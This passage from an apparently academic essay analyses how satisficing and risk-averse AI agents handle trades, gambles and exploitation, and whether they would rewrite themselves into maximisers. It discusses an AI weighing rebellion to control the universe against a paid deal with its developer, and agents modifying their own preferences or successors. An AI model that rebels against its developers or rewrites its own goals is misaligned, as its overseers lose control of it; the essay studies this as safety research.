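where a larger α makes the curve flatten sooner. The value approaches 1 but never reaches it. With α set to 0.1 to suit amounts near 10, the agent values 10 at 0.63, 20 at 0.86 and 100 at 0.99995.

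This agent won't give up any of its 100 for nothing. It also won't bet a sure 10 on double or nothing, since an even chance of 20 has an expected utility of only 0.43. If it holds a gamble that yields 10 on heads and 4 on tails, it will pay 4 for an extra 90 on heads, but then it will refuse to hand the 96 back. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that agents like this satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are immune to the usual money pumps.

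The agent can still sell its surplus for much less than its average value. It values the lottery 100/8 at about 0.775 and a sure 15 at about 0.777, so it must accept an offer of 15 for the lottery. The lottery averages 54, so the trader gains 39 on average. The agent would prefer an offer of 20, so competition between traders would help it, but a single trader could still make a large profit.

*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes these preferences partly because they would make a modest, reliable payment more attractive to an AI than a risky rebellion. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Outsiders could also buy the AI's services cheaply, but the paper argues that the AI would probably trust its developer more than an outsider, and that an outsider couldn't make up for lower trust by offering more money. This defence depends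 on the developer's reputation for paying.

The drawback of this repair is that the agent always wants more. If it has 100, it prefers 101 and would take any free opportunity to get it. It is cautious about larger gambles, though, and would risk all 100 for an enormous prize only if the chance of losing were less than about 1 in 22,000. *Risk-Averse AIs* says that AI systems with no desire for resources might be better, but would probably be very hard to train, because resources help with almost any goal and training tasks often require getting them.

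This curve also has no level that counts as enough, so it won't satisfy an owner who wants an agent that stops wanting more once it has 10. But it makes an agent accept the same bets whether it has $1 or $1 million, which is useful to a developer who doesn't want the AI to become bolder as it gets richer.

### Comparing and combining the repairs

The table shows how each repaired agent responds to the main offers.

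| Offer | Ties go to the higher average | Ties go to the current holding | Outcomes capped at 10 | Value always rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for a sure 100 | refuses | refuses | tie | refuses |
| 10/8 for 100/8 | refuses | refuses | tie | refuses |
| 20/0 for 100/8 | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| double or nothing with a sure 10 | tie, but keeps any winnings | refuses | refuses | refuses |
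| 16/0 for 18/2, to buy protection | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| a sure 15 for 100/8 | refuses | refuses | must accept | must accept |
| **Price of the repair** | no threshold is left | turns down gains above 10, and needs a holding to keep | pays heavily for small gains in certainty | always wants more |

An owner could also combine repairs, for example by capping each outcome and then breaking ties by expected value. The agent would then refuse to give up 90 for nothing. This ranking still differs from expected value, since the agent prefers a sure 10 to 100/0. An agent with only the cap is indifferent between paying 1 and paying 90 to insure its 100 against a small risk, whereas the combined agent would pay 1.

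However, the combined agent violates continuity. It prefers 100 to 10 and 10 to 0, but it prefers a sure 10 to any gamble between 100 and 0, even if the chance of 0 is one in a million. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes how someone might take advantage of this kind of preference. The agent will pay the same fixed sum to avoid a risk, however small the risk becomes. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitability" because the agent gets something for its money and doesn't face a guaranteed loss. This agent could pay as much as 90 if only one insurer were available.

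### Whether the agent would change itself

The owner might not have to make these changes if the agent can rewrite its own code. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that such an agent may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser generally achieves at least as high an expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So a satisficer that could reach its target could also reach it by becoming a maximiser, and this may be the simplest plan if the work is complicated and rewriting is easy.

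One commenter asked why a satisficer that expected to reach its target wouldn't be satisfied to stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not, because if staying the same were enough for an agent, it would never get anything done. But the threshold agent has a reason to act whenever its average is below 10 and it can raise it. Another commenter pointed out that an agent below its threshold can make the same decisions as a maximiser without becoming one.

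A third commenter described a case where rewriting does help. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so she expects an average of 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and average 9, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as one.

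Sally's problem comes from her tie rule, which is to take the first satisfactory offer. After winning the toss, she is indifferent between 9 and 10, and she would average 9 if she changed only that rule. Other commenters suggested that she could choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it. She would then plan to wait for the 10, and could still use her old tie rule to choose between plans that met her target.

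If Sally capped each outcome at 9 before averaging, she would score 8.5 whether she accepted the 9 or waited for the 10, so she would have no reason to change. An agent that caps outcomes this way may even have a reason not to become a maximiser. Suppose its cap is 10 and it expects to choose between a sure 10 and an even chance of 100 or 0. If it stays as it is, it will take the sure 10 and score 10. If it becomes a maximiser, it will take the gamble, which it now scores at 5 because it counts the 100 as 10.

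This is consistent with two formal results about agents with utility functions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that an agent won't modify itself if it takes the effects of modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a similar result for an agent that has enough computing power and changes itself only for a strict improvement. Neither result covers the threshold agent, because no utility function represents its ranking. The agent may also expect to settle later ties in ways it would object to now.

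The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think the same way in that respect. A satisficer fails this test because it may approve of a maximiser as its successor. Yudkowsky still calls it reflectively consistent, because it would also approve of another satisficer. The post *not all non maximisers become maximisers* denies that it is even reflectively consistent, since a satisficer sometimes prefers to become a maximiser. With a sure 100, the threshold agent would approve of either successor, but in Sally's position it would reject a successor that kept its tie rule.

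The post also describes an agent that tries to keep its expected utility between two bounds. It generally wouldn't become a maximiser, because maximising might take it above the upper bound. But this would be a very bad way to protect a surplus, because with bounds of 10 and 12, an agent holding 100 would want to get rid of at least 88.

The threshold agent has no motive to change when someone threatens to take 90 from a sure 100, but it can have one when the threat is to a lottery, as it did with 18/2. Suppose the agent holds 100/8 and knows that it will swap the 100 for 10 if the coin lands heads. It then expects to end up with 10/8, which averages 9 and is below its threshold, so it would strictly prefer to change its tie rule and keep 100/8.

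The agent would also pay a large fee for the change. If a programmer charges a fee f whichever way the coin lands, the agent's average after the change is 54 − f, which is better than 9 as long as f is below 45. A programmer could therefore charge 44 to prevent a loss that the agent counts as only 1. The owner would lose almost as much to the programmer as to the trader.

The agent may also prefer a small change to its preferences over becoming a maximiser. Bales warns that if an AI builds a successor with more orderly preferences, the successor may spend resources on things the original doesn't care about. For example, a threshold agent that uses trinkets to break ties would not want a successor that sold its trinkets for a penny each. Changing only how the agent settles the remaining ties would avoid this. Bales also doubts whether we should expect AI systems to modify themselves to avoid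 exploitation, even though changing code is easier than changing a human mind.

Training could still push an agent towards maximising, whatever it would choose for itself. *Absolutist AI* (2023) objects that arguments for this kind of pressure assume training rewards only the value of outcomes. Developers can also reward particular ways of choosing. For instance, they could reward a threshold agent for refusing tied swaps, even when accepting would leave it with enough. If they instead capped its reward at 10 in each round of training, the capped-outcome agent would get the highest average reward.
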